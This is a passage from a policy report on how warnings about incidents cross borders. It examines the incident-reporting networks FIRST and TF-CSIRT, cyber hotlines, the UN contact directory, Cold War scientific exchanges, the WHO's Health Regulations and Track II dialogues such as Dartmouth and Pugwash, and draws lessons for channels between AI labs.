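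A government that has had an accident will probably be found out, so staying silent gains it a day or two at most and damages its credibility. Its neighbours can also check an honest report against their own measurements, which makes the report worth sending. Neither reason to report applies while the material stays sealed in a building, because other countries can't detect it. For example, the IAEA can't tell from abroad whether the Isfahan plant contains any nuclear material.

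Many AI failures are closer to the accident in the sealed building. The theft of a model's weights releases no fallout for other countries to detect, and the lab that lost them may be the only party that knows. If a runaway system attacks a power network, the damage is visible and investigators can study the code and logs it leaves behind. But they may still blame the wrong country if the attack passed through servers in several, whereas the Swedes could use the wind direction to work out where the radiation came from. Players in RAND's exercises also did not know whom to blame.

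The IAEA also follows earthquake alerts and the press without waiting for governments to notify it, much as the World Health Organization can act on unofficial reports of disease. An AI incident host could do the same, but it would have no network of instruments to check those reports. The nearest equivalent would be logs from the victims' computers, which a government may be reluctant to show to a rival it suspects of the attack.

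## Computer emergency teams and cyber hotlines after 2022

Computer security specialists have shared logs and samples of attack code across borders for more than thirty years. Most of them work in computer emergency response teams (CERTs or CSIRTs), which help a country, company or university deal with attacks on its networks. GPPi's *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (2015) compares the teams to digital fire brigades. They began as a small, informal community, but governments now run many of them.

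### How the teams share warnings

Hundreds of these teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1989. FIRST (2017) counted 387 member teams in 83 countries, and by 2022 it had more than 600. A team needs two existing members to sponsor its application. One sponsor visits the team to check that it will protect the information it receives, according to FIRST (2020). Other members then review the application, and the board decides.

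Members mark sensitive messages with one of the four labels in FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol (2022). The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) explains the stricter labels in plain words.

- **RED:** only the people in the original exchange may see the message.
- **AMBER:** recipients may share it on a need-to-know basis within their organisation and with those who rely on it for security information. A stricter version, AMBER+STRICT, keeps it inside the organisation.
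- **GREEN:** recipients may share it with the wider security community but not with the public.
- **CLEAR:** anyone may see it.

A one-word label can take the place of a confidentiality contract, but only if the sender trusts the receiver to respect it. Serge Droz, a member of FIRST's board, said in *Global Incident Response* (2022) that teams build this trust by starting with small cases and getting to know each other at conferences, in what he called the "beer-to-beer network". Teams also need a shared vocabulary. African teams told Droz that big technology companies never answered their questions, and the companies said that the questions made no sense. The two groups were using words such as "phishing" differently. Droz also warned against housing a response team inside an intelligence service, as Britain did, because foreign teams then wonder why they should talk to it.

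The response to a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued digital certificates for websites, shows how well the network can work. In August 2011 an internet user in Iran asked publicly why Chrome was giving warnings about Gmail. Germany's national team noticed the post and traced the problem to a false certificate from DigiNotar. Although the German team had no formal agreement with the Dutch government's team, it passed the case to them. The Dutch team contacted DigiNotar and Google, and Google alerted Microsoft and Mozilla.

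Most of the victims were in Iran, but the responders told the Iranians nothing. Droz said that talking to them would have caused most Western security teams legal trouble under American sanctions. So sanctions were already cutting victims off from the network eight years before FIRST suspended a member over export rules.

### Huawei in 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List. Sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules generally requires a licence. After the department changed its rules again in August, FIRST took legal advice and suspended Huawei, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei suspended from global forum aimed at combating cybersecurity breaches*. TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, dates the end of Huawei's membership to 2 September.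 According to Fierce Telecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*, FIRST said that it regretted the decision but had to "meet these evolving regulations", and that it would work with Huawei and the department's export control office. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, were members at the time, and TechNode (2019) mentioned no action against them.

The department had already issued a temporary licence that covered cybersecurity research and the disclosure of software flaws to Huawei. FIRST suspended the company anyway, probably because members also exchange attack code and information about attackers, and an association cannot easily check every message against a licence.

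Confidentiality makes members willing to share, but it also creates the legal problem. American export rules generally do not cover published information, so a team could post a warning for Huawei to read, but it might need a licence to send the same warning only to members. The most sensitive warnings are therefore the hardest to send legally, and AI labs would have the same difficulty with details they did not want to publish.

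The Commerce Department later allowed several kinds of exchange with Huawei to continue. Lanka Business News carried a statement about one of them from IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes journals. DLA Piper's *US Department of Commerce clears Huawei to participate in international standards organizations* (2020) describes another.

| Measure | What it allowed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification to IEEE, 2019 | Huawei staff could review and edit papers | Publishing only |
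| Temporary licence, May 2019 to August 2020 | Running existing networks, supporting existing devices, security research and disclosure of flaws | The department renewed it for short periods, then ended it |
| Standards exemption, June 2020 | Sharing less sensitive technology with members of a standards organisation | Only to develop or revise a standard |
| Permanent security exemption, August 2020 | Security research and disclosure of flaws | No general permission to share technology |

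The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) gives the reasons for the permanent exemption. The bureau had asked the public whether to keep the temporary licence and received 25 comments. Companies and trade associations argued that phones without security updates would endanger the networks they connect to, including American ones. Twelve individual or anonymous commenters wanted the licence to end at once. The bureau ended the permissions for networks and devices but kept the one for security work, which it did not want the Entity List to hinder. The law firm Davis Polk called the remaining permission "very narrow" in *Commerce Department Further Clamps Down on Huawei* (2020).

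The exemption did not bring Huawei back into FIRST. Huawei's TF-CSIRT entry, last changed in November 2025, still lists it as a non-member of FIRST. TF-CSIRT also declined to accredit Huawei's team in late August 2020, two weeks after the exemption took effect, and again in December 2024, without giving reasons. Huawei did join a network of teams from African and Islamic countries in January 2021, so it now receives warnings through different partners. An exemption can remove the legal obstacle to an exchange, but members must still be willing to readmit the other side.

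### Russia and Belarus in 2022

TF-CSIRT suspended RU-CERT, a Russian team it had accredited since 2005, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 28 March, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) announced that FIRST had temporarily suspended the industrial security team of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky said the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust".

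Droz said that the sanctions had forced FIRST to suspend all its Russian members, which he thought made as little sense as sanctioning medical supplies. The American rules that Curtis (2022) summarises required licences for a wide range of exports to Russia, and the United States took similar measures against Belarus. Droz mainly complained that such rules restrict "technology" without clearly defining it. He said an expensive lawyer will advise that malware is technology too, so a researcher who sends a sample to a friend abroad may need an export licence. An association that must choose between breaking sanctions and losing a few members will usually drop the members.

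There is less evidence about Belarus. CovertAction Magazine, an outlet hostile to American foreign policy, reports that FIRST excluded Belarusian teams as well. It also lists the excluded Russian teams, which include the central bank's team and several private security companies.

Sanctions law does not explain every suspension that spring. On 1 March CENTR (2022), the association of European internet domain registries, suspended the Russian registry and said it needed to "safeguard trust" among its members, who include the Ukrainian registry. It did not cite a legal duty. TF-CSIRT acted about a month before Kaspersky disclosed its letter from FIRST, which suggests TF-CSIRT did not wait for the same legal advice. Even if the sanctions had exempted incident response, some of these networks would probably still have suspended their Russian members.

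It has since become harder for the Russian teams to return. In June 2024 the United States added Kaspersky companies to the Entity List for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities (Federal Register, 2024). *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cybersecurity Picked a Side* (Uren, 2025) describes a study by the think tank CNA, which found that Kaspersky and two other Russian security companies had moved closer to the state since the invasion. Their exclusion may be partly responsible, since they lost foreign partners and customers, but the shift also gives foreign teams a better reason to keep them out. FIRST's announcements from June to mid-November 2026 include no readmission of Russian members.

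### What the suspensions cost

Nobody seems to have published a case in which a warning failed to arrive because of these suspensions. Droz's most specific prediction was that other teams would lose Kaspersky's research on hacking by the American government, which he said no other serious antivirus company examined. TechNode warned that Huawei's suspension could put its users at risk. Both are plausible, but neither is evidence of damage. Such evidence would be hard to find because a team that never receives a warning usually does not know it existed. The DigiNotar case is better evidence because the responders knew who the victims were and still did not contact them.

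Public posts and personal contacts may have replaced some of the lost communication. Kaspersky can still publish its findings for anyone to read, but it has lost early access to confidential warnings. That access matters most in the first hours of an attack.

A government can also obstruct the network by discouraging its own engineers from reporting flaws abroad. Engineers at Alibaba discovered a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, and reported it to the Apache team that maintains Log4j. According to Droz, the Chinese government complained that Alibaba should have told it first, and the company got into serious trouble. Other engineers may now hesitate to warn foreigners directly.

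UN member states agreed in 2015 on voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, one of which is that states should not harm each other's response teams. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* names FIRST among the organisations that could help such teams cooperate across borders. But the norm covers only attacks on the teams and misuse of them, so a government can comply with it while its export rules stop anyone from sending those teams a file.

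### Cyber hotlines between governments

Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on a cyber link in June 2013. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) describes an email channel between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and a separate link between their emergency response teams. The centers already had staff on duty at all hours, so they could handle messages about cyber incidents at any time. VOA adds that the channel had a template for crisis messages.

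The Obama administration did not use the channel until 31 October 2016, according to The Independent. American intelligence agencies had already publicly accused Russia of interfering in the presidential election, which was eight days away. The message concerned malicious activity against state election systems. In a part quoted by NBC Philadelphia, the administration warned that international law, "including the law for armed conflict", applied to actions in cyberspace.

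CyberScoop reported that an American official had told the Washington Post that Moscow's reply was "noncommittal". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". It is impossible to tell whether the message caused this, because Washington had also publicly accused Russia on 7 October. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, later denied that the channel was special and called it an ordinary telephone line for heads of state.

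The episode shows that the link worked when relations were bad. It offers little evidence of whether either government would use the link to admit its own failure, because the sender was the injured party and the message was closer to a threat than a notification.

Cooperation on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, went further but ended sooner. After a ransomware attack closed a major American fuel pipeline in May 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin agreed in Geneva that their experts would discuss the problem. On 14 January 2022 Russia's Federal Security Service announced that it had raided the REvil gang and detained 14 people at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. In April Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that the United States had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel.

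That is Russia's account of who ended it, but the invasion would have made the work very difficult either way. The work required Russian police to arrest people based on American information, and the American government to accept Russia as a partner in law enforcement. The test messages between the risk reduction centres, which continued, didn't require either government to do anything for the other.

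The United States and China set up their own cybercrime hotline after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015. The two governments promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and not to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their companies. Ministers were to meet twice a year, and officials could use the hotline when a request got stuck. The hotline opened in 2016, and the ministers had met three times by December of that year.

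The Trump administration replaced these meetings with a broader dialogue, which met in October 2017 and at which the two governments promised to keep the hotline. Neither government seems to have announced another meeting or described an emergency in which the hotline helped. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise about trade secrets. The hotline seems to have lapsed through neglect, which was likely because it existed to unblock requests made under a political agreement and had little use once the two sides stopped working on that agreement.

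### The United Nations directory

While these arrangements were closing, governments agreed to create a new one open to all of them. UN expert groups had recommended a directory of national contact points in 2013 and 2015, as UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) recounts. On 8 January 2024, the UN invited every member state to nominate contacts. By the launch on 9 May, 92 had done so, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The directory lists both technical and diplomatic contacts, so an engineer's warning and a foreign ministry's question can go to different people.

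UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) notes that states reached consensus on the directory and on a permanent UN forum on ICT security despite worsening tensions. Russia supports the directory and has helped shape it, although FIRST had suspended Russian response teams. At the new forum's meeting in July 2026, the Russian delegation called for improvements to the directory and proposed cyber exercises under UN auspices, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian information security association.

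It is not yet clear that an inclusive official directory is more durable than a network of experts. FIRST's members exchange attack code and confidential findings, which export law may treat as technology, while the directory provides names and contact details, which raise far fewer sanctions concerns. The directory also opened two years after the invasion, so it has not been tested by another rupture of that size. FIRST has kept most of its members from rival countries. Chinese teams still belong, and American teams can work with them because the 2019 export rules targeted particular companies, not the whole country.

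Governments listed in the directory are not obliged to answer. UNIDIR's *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building* (2023) recommended regular reminders to update entries and described "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to reply to a test message. The UN planned its first ping for 10 June 2024, a month after the directory's launch. The results of such tests matter more than the number of members, because many listed contacts may not reply, as the IAEA's tests showed.

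Small countries have a more basic difficulty, which is finding enough officials to run each channel. At the UN, Vanuatu's delegate supported the directory but said that the same handful of officials had to run every channel their government joined. The delegate asked for clear guidance on which channel served which purpose. According to the UN record, confidence comes from "the certainty of what happens when one is used". A separate AI incident line would add to these officials' work, so for many governments it may make more sense to add an AI contact to the existing directory.

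## Scientific exchanges: academies, weapons laboratories and virologists

Computer emergency teams dropped Huawei, and later their Russian members, partly because the teams exchange material that export rules treat as technology. Scientists have faced similar suspicion for much longer. Critics say scientific exchanges with a rival state leak secrets and make its government look respectable, while supporters say they build trust that both sides can draw on in an emergency. The evidence comes from meetings between the American and Soviet academies of sciences, joint work by nuclear weapons laboratories, and data sharing among virologists.

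### The academies and Sakharov's exile

In January 1958 the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement on cultural and technical exchanges. At Moscow's request, it left the two countries' academies to work out their own programme, which they did in 1959 and then renewed every two years. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reports that visits peaked in the mid-1970s at 167 person-months a year in each direction. By 1981 the academies had also held 23 workshops in fields from mathematics to the life sciences.

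The programme always depended on both governments. The Soviet academy's institutes belonged to the state, American agencies paid for much of the American side, and either government could refuse a visa. Washington often withheld approval for the technical exchanges Moscow wanted, to get the cultural exchanges it wanted itself.

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had become a prominent dissident. According to *The Exile of Sakharov* (1980), a report in the underground Soviet bulletin Khronika tekushchikh sobytii, police stopped the car taking him to work on 22 January 1980. The government exiled him to the city of Gorky. The US National Academy of Sciences had elected him a foreign associate, and in February its council suspended all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives with the Soviet Union for six months. *US academy suspends exchanges with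 Soviet Union*, a news report in Nature, named a conference on laser beams as the first meeting affected. The council later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

Visits by individual scientists continued, because the council left them to each person's conscience. American physicists disagreed about whether to continue. Physics Today (1980) listed arguments in favour, including that most Russian scientists had no part in the exile and that visitors could meet dissidents. The Caltech theorist Kip Thorne continued a ten-year-old joint research programme, while others refused to show Soviet visitors around their laboratories. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had to cancel a Soviet team's long summer stay because key physicists would not take part, Physics Today reported. That December the American academy's president, Philip Handler, told a European security conference in Madrid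 that science without communication is "essentially pointless" (*Statement by Philip Handler*, 1980). By then his academy had been refusing joint meetings for ten months.

### The arms control committee

The academy exempted arms control from the suspension. In May 1980 it set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control with 16 members, chaired by Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech. The committee proposed closed talks with Soviet scientists. Each side would pass recommendations from the talks to its own government with little publicity.

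The Soviet academy could not accept the proposal on its own, according to a secret Soviet file translated in Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). On 16 December 1980 the secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee approved preliminary talks. It also told the academy to submit the delegation's members and instructions for approval, after agreeing them with the foreign ministry and the party's science department.

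This control helped the Americans because the scientists they met had permission to talk and a way to reach the Soviet leadership, which an independent professor would have lacked. But it also made the committee unlikely to pass on unwelcome news, since a delegate who mentioned a Soviet accident without instructions would have taken a serious personal risk.

The two groups held an exploratory meeting in June 1981 and their first full meeting in January 1982. By 2004 they had met 30 times. Their early meetings took place during some of the worst years of the Cold War, including 1983, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner.

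### Weapons laboratories in Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed, its nuclear weapons complex ran short of money but still held thousands of warheads and enough material to make tens of thousands more. In 1992 American and Russian weapons scientists started working together to protect the warheads and material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, was a leading figure on the American side.

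The work was mostly about safety and security. The American Energy Department paid for fences, surveillance cameras and equipment to track nuclear material at dozens of Russian sites, though some planned upgrades were unfinished when cooperation stopped, according to HSToday. Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, credits the joint work with helping to prevent disaster. Russia had no serious nuclear accident, lost very little material and had no weapon stolen. Hecker championed the programme, and nobody can know what would have happened without it, but the dangers of the 1990s were real.

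Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, and the two governments then took the programme apart in stages:

- **From February 2014** neither government let its weapons scientists meet the other side's or attend its conferences.
- **In the first half of 2014** the Energy Department slowed projects that would have sent scientists to each other's laboratories to discuss reactor safety, according to the Pulitzer Center.
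- **In December 2014**, at a meeting in a Moscow hotel, Russian officials said that the state nuclear company Rosatom would no longer accept American help with security at a number of its sites, as Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015) recounts.
- **In autumn 2016** Moscow ended agreements on research reactors and scientific research, and suspended one on disposing of plutonium.

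Washington offered to continue security work but not science or nuclear energy, while Moscow wanted the science but no longer the security work at its own sites. Hecker (2016) complains that each treated the other's preference as a favour to grant, when both countries needed all of the cooperation. Moscow also came to describe the 1990s as a time when Washington had exploited Russia's weakness. Hecker rejects that account, but it helps explain why a richer Russia turned down the fences and cameras. Putin also set conditions unrelated to the laboratories for resuming cooperation, including a smaller NATO presence in eastern Europe and compensation for sanctions.

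Every laboratory visit needed a new approval, which an official could withhold, whereas the treaty messages that the risk reduction centres kept sending did not. In the previous few years the governments had signed agreements that gave the laboratories a legal basis for further work, but neither government would use them.

### Weapons laboratories in China

The American programme with China was smaller and more cautious. The State Department asked for it in July 1994, and American laboratories worked mainly with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes it from the viewpoint of a project manager at Sandia, one of the American laboratories. Both sides called the exchanges unofficial, and no government officials took part, but officials in both countries supervised them closely. The United States sent China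 no money.

| Subject | What the laboratories did | Position in mid-1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and accounting for nuclear material | Equipped a vault near Beijing with Chinese measuring instruments and American sensors and software | Demonstration due in July |
| Atmospheric modelling | Compared ways of working back from measurements to the source of a release | In progress |
| Export controls | Held a workshop on how weapons scientists advise governments | Held in August 1997 |
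| Seismic signals from mines | Proposed studying them together, to help tell mining blasts from nuclear tests | Both Chinese institutes declined |

The atmospheric work came closest to meeting the needs of an incident channel, and Prindle lists regional emergency response among its aims. If radiation had crossed a border, scientists on both sides could have judged where it came from using methods they had already compared. The seismic project failed because one Chinese institute considered it outside its remit and the other feared that the data would reveal the power of past Chinese tests.

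In 1999 a committee of the US Congress issued the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing nuclear secrets from American weapons laboratories. China denied it, and American experts on the spread of nuclear weapons doubted the charges, according to the Pulitzer Center. The US-China arms control exchange programme stopped completely. According to Busch (2002), in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, the programme was cleared of any involvement in the scandal, yet three years later nobody had authority to renew the contacts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) says the programme had elaborate controls from the start. The laboratory was defending its own work, but Busch's account supports it.

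The United States and China later resumed cooperation, holding a second demonstration of nuclear accounting technology in 2005 and signing a memorandum on a joint training centre in 2011, according to Pacific Forum. Unlike the Russian programme, which ended because of an unrelated quarrel, the Chinese programme ended because it came under suspicion itself, and it did not resume until some years after it was cleared. A channel between frontier labs could attract the same suspicion, since its members would be the people with the most valuable secrets.

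### The genome that Shanghai released

In January 2020 a team led by Zhang Yongzhen at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Centre had the complete genome of the new coronavirus spreading in Wuhan. On 11 January the virologist Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney posted the sequence on a public website on behalf of Zhang's group. The posting, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), is dated 10 January, perhaps because of time zones. The sequence allowed laboratories abroad to begin designing tests without a sample of the virus.

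The posting lists the Wuhan and national disease control centres among the group's collaborators, so it was not a purely private act, but the team published the information before the authorities did. The next day the authorities ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification" and gave no reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close*. The laboratory shut temporarily on 13 January. A source there said the closure had hampered urgent research. The timing looks like punishment, though no official said so.

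China still had diplomatic contact with the rest of the world that month, so this is a case of a government restricting its own scientists, not of a diplomatic rupture. But it is one of the clearest examples of scientists delivering an urgent warning across a border. Zhang's group needed a colleague abroad and a website, and did not need any foreign government to respond. The senders faced consequences, as Alibaba did after its engineers reported the Log4j flaw to a foreign team first.

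### How the WHO can act on unofficial reports

The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), offer another way to get information when a government stays silent. Governments adopted the first version in 1951 and the present framework in 2005, according to *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness*. Like the nuclear convention, the regulations require governments to give notice, in this case within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. But Article 9 of the 2005 text also allows the WHO to consider reports from anyone else, such as doctors, newspapers or foreign laboratories.

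The WHO must assess such a report and ask the government concerned to verify it before acting. The WHO may keep the source's identity confidential only when it has good reason. The government has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request. If it then refuses the WHO's offer to work together, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger is serious enough.

When a warning comes from somebody else, a government that would rather say nothing only has to confirm or deny it, which is easier than volunteering a failure. Refusing to answer is also risky, because other countries may hear the news anyway.

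The rule worked imperfectly in 2020. By its own account, the WHO learned of the Wuhan cases from online sources on 31 December and asked Beijing about them the next day. Beijing provided information on 3 January, about a day late. The rule also lets the WHO decide which reports to follow up. Jim O'Neill, the American deputy health secretary, accused the WHO of ignoring a warning about Wuhan at the end of 2019 from Taiwan, which is not a member. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026) reports the accusation as part of Washington's case for leaving.

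### After the American withdrawal

President Trump announced on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, and the government declared the withdrawal complete a year later. *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), a statement carried by the American disease control agency, attributes the decision to the WHO's handling of the pandemic, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from member states. The government stopped funding the WHO and recalled all its staff from there.

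Early in 2025 the CDC stopped sending routine influenza surveillance data to the WHO, a collaboration that went back 73 years, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. A WHO official said that the United States still reported individual human cases of new influenza strains under the Health Regulations. Washington and Moscow made a similar distinction in 2023, when they stopped exchanging treaty data but kept sending launch notices. The influenza case reports, however, date from the notice period before withdrawal, when the United States was still a WHO member. According to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, withdrawal also takes the country out of the global network that shares influenza samples.

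An outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo provided the first serious test of what the United States would miss:

- **February 2026** The outbreak began, though nobody declared it until May, the WHO later concluded, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026).
- **About 5 May** The WHO issued an alert about an illness with high mortality in Ituri province, as The Intercept (2026) reported.
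- **14 May** A laboratory in Kinshasa analysed blood samples. The CDC learned of the outbreak that day, one of its officials said later, according to Michigan Public (2026).
- **15 May** The analysis confirmed a strain of Ebola, and the authorities declared an outbreak.

Christensen Institute's *The WHO and Ebola* therefore puts the American delay at nine days. That is a reasonable count of the days between two dates, but a weak measure of the harm done by withdrawal. CDC (2026) says that the health ministries of Congo and Uganda told the agency as soon as they had confirmed cases. This is compatible with the other dates, because the WHO's alert concerned deaths that nobody had yet explained. It is unclear whether American officials saw that alert.

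Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that the United States would typically have heard sooner and that the reason for the delay is unclear, though some experts pointed to the US withdrawal from the WHO. Washington had also closed USAID, its foreign aid agency. Mirugwe's *The cost of blind spots* (2026) reports that USAID had paid for disease surveillance, laboratories and the rapid transport of samples, and that the government ended about 83 per cent of its programmes. The closure could explain why everyone, including the WHO, missed the outbreak for some ten weeks, whereas leaving the WHO could explain at most the nine days that followed. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that American funding still arrived as fast as in earlier outbreaks, or faster.

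The withdrawal may do more damage by weakening the host. 林 reports that the WHO cut its basic budget for 2026–27 by 21 per cent, to 4.2 billion dollars, and lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025. Other governments had also reduced their contributions. The Health Regulations still allow the organisation to follow up rumours, but it has fewer people to do so.

### Leaks, respectability and the record on warnings

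The charge of espionage has some basis. In 1982 a panel of the American academy, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University, found that the Soviet Union had sometimes assigned exchange visitors to collect information outside their agreed subjects. The panel also found that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet military, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for an insignificant part of it. The academy was judging its own programme, but more than 25 evaluations by government bodies and others in the 1970s and early 1980s generally agreed that little of military value had leaked through the exchanges.

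The academy exchanges leaked little, largely because the two sides hardly cooperated on anything of military significance. That is a point in their favour, but it also makes them a poor way to raise an alarm, because scientists who stay away from sensitive work will seldom know when it goes wrong. The weapons laboratories worked much closer to secret material, and some information did escape. Critics in Congress had worried about leaks to China, but this information went to the United States. American scientists and intelligence staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon sites. What they learned about the rock and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026), so the Chinese institute that refused to share seismic data had good reason to be careful.

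The complaint about respectability applies mainly to public events. The National Research Council itself says that the academies' workshops were highly visible and signalled to scientists that cooperation between political adversaries was acceptable. The American academy suspended those workshops in 1980 but kept private visits and closed talks on arms control, so it could protest without losing touch with the people who advised the Kremlin on nuclear weapons.

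The protest achieved little for Sakharov, who was still in Gorky in 1985. By then the council had concluded that its links with the Soviet academy were too weak to help in human rights cases, and after much argument it restored the full programme. The Soviet academy gradually began to answer questions about imprisoned scientists, but its answers were usually unhelpful. It would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up fewer than a tenth of the names. In 1988 its president publicly admitted that the Soviet human rights record was unsatisfactory. Soviet politics had changed so much between 1985 and 1988 that the exchanges deserve only a small part of the credit.

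These exchanges have produced few documented warnings. The National Research Council's account of the Cold War exchanges includes no case of one academy alerting the other to an accident, although the programme was running when Chernobyl exploded. The laboratory programmes made accidents and thefts less likely, which may be more valuable than a warning, but there is no documented case of either one sending an alert. The clear success is the viral genome, which scientists released to everyone at once. A frontier lab could also warn people abroad about a runaway system's behaviour by publishing what it knew, but it could not safely publish a flaw that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it.

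## Unofficial dialogues: from Pugwash to AI safety meetings

The American academy's arms control committee, which kept meeting Soviet scientists while the academy boycotted joint seminars, is one example of an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue. Several of these dialogues continued through ruptures that stopped official talks. Supporters credit them with easing wars and crises, but much of the evidence comes from participants, who are likely to remember their own meetings as important.

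### How a message reaches a government

In the mid-2000s American and Chinese officials were not discussing nuclear strategy, so Washington sponsored an unofficial dialogue on it. According to Pacific Forum (2024), the dialogue brought together think-tank experts, retired officials and military leaders, and some serving officials, which made it Track 1.5. Governments can also send observers. For example, serving officers from both countries observed one meeting of retired American and Chinese officers (Stimson Center, *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative*).

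Herbert York, an American nuclear physicist who took part in several unofficial dialogues, thought it was easy to invite former officials but hard to invite future ones. Yevgeny Primakov, for example, attended such meetings decades before he became Russia's foreign minister.

Governments sometimes brief the participants beforehand. The Wire China (2024) reported that in November 2023, a week before Presidents Biden and Xi met, Pentagon and White House officials gave a group of retired American officers a question to probe in Beijing. Participants also report back afterwards. According to Defense One's *Breaking Down US-Russian Distrust With Time, Talk, and Meals* (2016), members of a US-Russian group took their findings to senior officials in the State Department and Moscow, including that an accident between their countries' forces in Syria could escalate.

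A visiting delegation may also meet the other side's leaders. According to the Stimson Center, retired American officers have met General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. Most messages, though, pass through at least two people before reaching an official, and each person can soften or misunderstand them.

### The Dartmouth Conference

In 1959, President Eisenhower asked Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, whether American and Soviet citizens could meet regularly, so that some communication would continue "when government relations go sour". Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat who later led the American side of the meetings, recounts this in an interview, Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992*. The first meeting took place at Dartmouth College in October 1960. The Soviet participants needed official permission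 to attend.

The organisers wanted conversation, so nobody read papers. Opening statements lasted about ten minutes and later speakers had four or five. Participants could not tell outsiders who had said what. The Kettering Foundation, which ran the American side, later published the substance of the talks, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record*. Primakov insisted that each meeting start where the previous one had stopped, so that nobody repeated old complaints.

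The third conference coincided with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Saunders believed the week created lasting bonds between the participants, but he did not claim that any of them carried messages.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, participants at a full meeting in 1981 discussed why détente had failed. The Soviet participants insisted that Afghanistan had nothing to do with arms control, and that President Carter had used it as an excuse to drop the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons. The Americans replied that no government could get such a treaty ratified while the public distrusted Moscow so deeply. Saunders recalled that by 1983 or 1984 some of the same Soviet participants accepted that the two issues were connected. Two or three years is far too slow for an emergency, but misunderstandings of this kind can make an emergency worse.

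The 1981 meeting also set up a task force on regional conflicts, which Saunders and Primakov chaired. Some months before Moscow announced in February 1988 that it would withdraw from Afghanistan, Yuli Vorontsov, a senior official in the Soviet foreign ministry, questioned the task force's members for two hours about how strong and united the Afghan resistance was. The American secretary of state arrived the next day to discuss the same war. Saunders could not say whether Vorontsov used anything the group had told him.

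Saunders told his interviewer that it is very hard to prove such talks made a difference at a particular moment. He thought they mainly affected the people who took part, since many of the Soviet writers behind Gorbachev's new foreign policy had attended Dartmouth or similar dialogues. That is plausible, but those writers had many other reasons to change their minds, and neither government can be shown to have adopted a Dartmouth proposal.

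### Pugwash in the missile crisis

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 and take their name from the Canadian village where scientists first met. Kraft and Sachse (2020) trace them to an appeal against nuclear weapons by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

Accounts of what Pugwash did during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 vary. British Pugwash (2025) describes its scientists as an unofficial channel between the American and Soviet governments. A 1989 Financial Times article credited them with conveying an offer to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Joseph Rotblat, then secretary general, claimed much less. In a 1972 history quoted in *McNamara and Pugwash* (2009), he wrote that he had telephoned Washington and Moscow almost continuously for several days to arrange an emergency meeting of scientists in London. Both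 governments approved it very quickly, but the crisis ended before anyone met.

Rotblat's version is the most credible, because he made the calls and had every reason to exaggerate. It shows that an existing network could win approval for a meeting within days, even during the worst crisis of the Cold War, but that a crisis can be over by then.

### The 1967 message to Hanoi

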